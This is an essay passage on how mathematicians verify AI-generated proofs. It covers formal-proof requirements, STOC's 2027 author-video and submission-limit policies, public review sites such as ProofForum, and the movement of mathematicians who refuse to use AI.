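Mathematicians disagree about which of these checks authors should have to do. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) wants anyone reporting an AI-produced result to supply a formal proof, the exact prompts and a human explanation. Boldt accepts that a formal statement may not match the text and that proof checkers can have bugs, but considers a formal proof much easier to check than a long, unfamiliar argument. Boldt answers the objection that human-written papers don't face these requirements by arguing that people reporting AI results have done less work and should carry a heavier burden of proof.

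The Leiden Declaration asks individual authors for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate". Castillo-Ramirez thinks that formalizing every paper would be slow and expensive, and that most papers don't need that much certainty. Requiring formal proofs also makes less sense for a textbook chapter whose main risk is inconsistent notation.

An AI check before posting is much cheaper. Writing on Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger recommends one, and Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer a check at submission and have referees examine any specific objections. Castillo-Ramirez also wants a public record of the errors reported in each paper and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Authors may not want to upload unpublished work, though the organizers of STOC's 2026 feedback program promised not to store papers or use them for training.

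STOC allows AI for its 2027 conference but tests whether authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, each person may be an author on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. A human author must also appear on camera to explain the work in a private video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

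Even with the limit of five, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, though there might have been even more without the limit. Watching a video for every paper would take at least 555 hours, and the videos can show only that an author understands the argument, since a good speaker can explain a false theorem. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, reviewers may stop reading after the first twelve pages, so acceptance doesn't mean that anyone has checked every equation.

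Public review sites let people share the checking after a paper is released. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a site where mathematicians can find gaps, suggest repairs and simplify AI-written proofs. Trombetti has posted AI-written papers there without checking every detail, partly to see what readers find. Such a site may save experts from repeating each other's work, but it also shifts checking from the person who generated the paper to volunteers. A paper may also have no objections because nobody has read it.

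Others want mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) argues that people understand a proof by writing it, so having a model write it removes much of its value even if every equation is right. Weinreich expects verifying AI proofs to be boring and thinks that companies will eventually hand that work to machines too, though some mathematicians hope that prestige will shift to those who do it. The essay also objects to AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and to the danger of systems that people can't control.

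Refusal to use AI has organized support. Weinreich's appeal led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September. A separate statement by Fields Medalists criticized a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. It had 8,000 signatories, but signing it didn't commit anyone to giving up AI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a range of positions, including Tasmin Chu's call for mathematicians not to work with AI companies or test their models.

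Some early-career mathematicians are uncomfortable with the lack of shared rules. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent hopes for enough agreement to stop using AI "shamefully" alone and use it openly with colleagues. Another would use AI only if regulation solved nearly all of its ethical problems.

Weinreich and the STOC committee disagree about whether mathematicians should use AI, but both want authors to show that they understand their work. Weinreich proposes that journals recognize anyone who can explain a paper in full detail to skeptical experts as a co-owner, even after publication. Such an explanation can take as long as a graduate course, while the STOC committee asks for half an hour.
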